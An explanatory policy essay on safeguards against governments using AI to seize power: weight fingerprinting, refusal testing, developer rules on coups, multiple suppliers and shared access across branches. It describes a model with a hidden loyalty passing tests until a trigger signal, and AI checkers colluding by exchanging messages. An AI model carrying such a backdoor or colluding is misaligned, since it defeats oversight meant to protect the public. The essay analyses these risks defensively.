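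An inspector could enforce that rule by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved model and comparing it with that of the copy in use, because even a tiny change to the weights gives a different fingerprint. The inspector would need access to the machine that actually gives the orders. A matching fingerprint also does not show that the approved model was law-abiding. If inspectors gave the model 1,000 realistic unlawful orders and it refused them all, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it would obey fewer than 0.3 per cent of such orders, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But a model with a secret loyalty could pass this test by behaving well until it received a particular signal.

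The Pentagon might not accept such a model. It asked Anthropic only for lawful uses, which a law-following system would allow. But the D.C. Circuit let it exclude a supplier whose training might stop a model from doing what the Pentagon considered authorised. A law-following model would refuse an authorised task if it classified the task as unlawful, even if Pentagon lawyers considered it lawful. Congress could remove this obstacle by stating that refusing a clearly unlawful order is never a supply-chain risk.

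### What developers say about seizing power

Anthropic has the most explicit published rule. The constitution it issued for Claude in January 2026 lists a few things the model must never do, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic asks. The company compares Claude to a soldier or official who can refuse to take part, and tells it to judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through fair processes, remain accountable and act openly. But Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. An exception would matter most for versions used by governments.

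In late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models behave, addressed coups less directly. It ruled out using the models for mass surveillance, persecution or undermining participation in civic life, which would cover many steps in a coup, but it didn't treat coups as a separate category. In February 2025, by contrast, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

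These policies would help most against an opportunist who asks a standard model for a plan. They bind a government only if they also apply to the version of the model it buys, and even then the developer can rewrite them.

### Several suppliers and shared access

Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several companies to guard against hidden loyalties. This can also make one company's refusal useless, as Hegseth implied when he told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from". Whether refusal works depends on whether the government needs all of its suppliers or only one.

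Suppose four developers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of refusing to help with an unlawful project. If the government needs only one developer, it fails only when all four refuse, about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). If it needs all four, because each controls part of the system or must confirm the order, the chance of stopping the project rises to about 94 per cent. Armed forces could apply this to their most dangerous weapons by requiring two models from different companies to classify an order as lawful before a weapon fires. Commanders would dislike the delay, and an enemy could block the weapon by disabling either model.

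Collusion would defeat this arrangement. A president could pressure both companies at once, or the companies could agree privately to supply whatever the government wanted. The AI models checking an order might also coordinate, so they should not be able to exchange messages.

Different suppliers may also fail together by accident. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. Language models also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Developers train their models on much of the same public data and sometimes on each other's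 outputs. Their models may also run in the same cloud, so one compromised data centre could affect them all.

Sharing access would also keep the president from having far better AI than Congress and the courts. A congressional committee with a comparable model could search thousands of contracts for unusual terms, and a court could use one to question an agency's technical claims. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, announced that Claude Gov would be available to all three branches. But the GSA is part of the executive branch, and it suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform for agencies the day Trump issued his order against the company. Congress and the courts would have more secure access through their own contracts, paid for from their own budgets.

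Wider access also spreads dangerous abilities. Some participants in a trial of Anthropic's Mythos models reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen, a government contractor, said one analyst had checked eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many they have repaired. A legislature could use such a model to check that an agency's systems are secure, but a disloyal legislative staffer could use it to break into them.

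For this reason, when Anthropic offered the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through Amazon's government cloud in December, it required security teams to pass the company's checks before getting access. That keeps a powerful hacking tool from most people who would misuse it, but it also lets a private company decide which parts of the government can have it.
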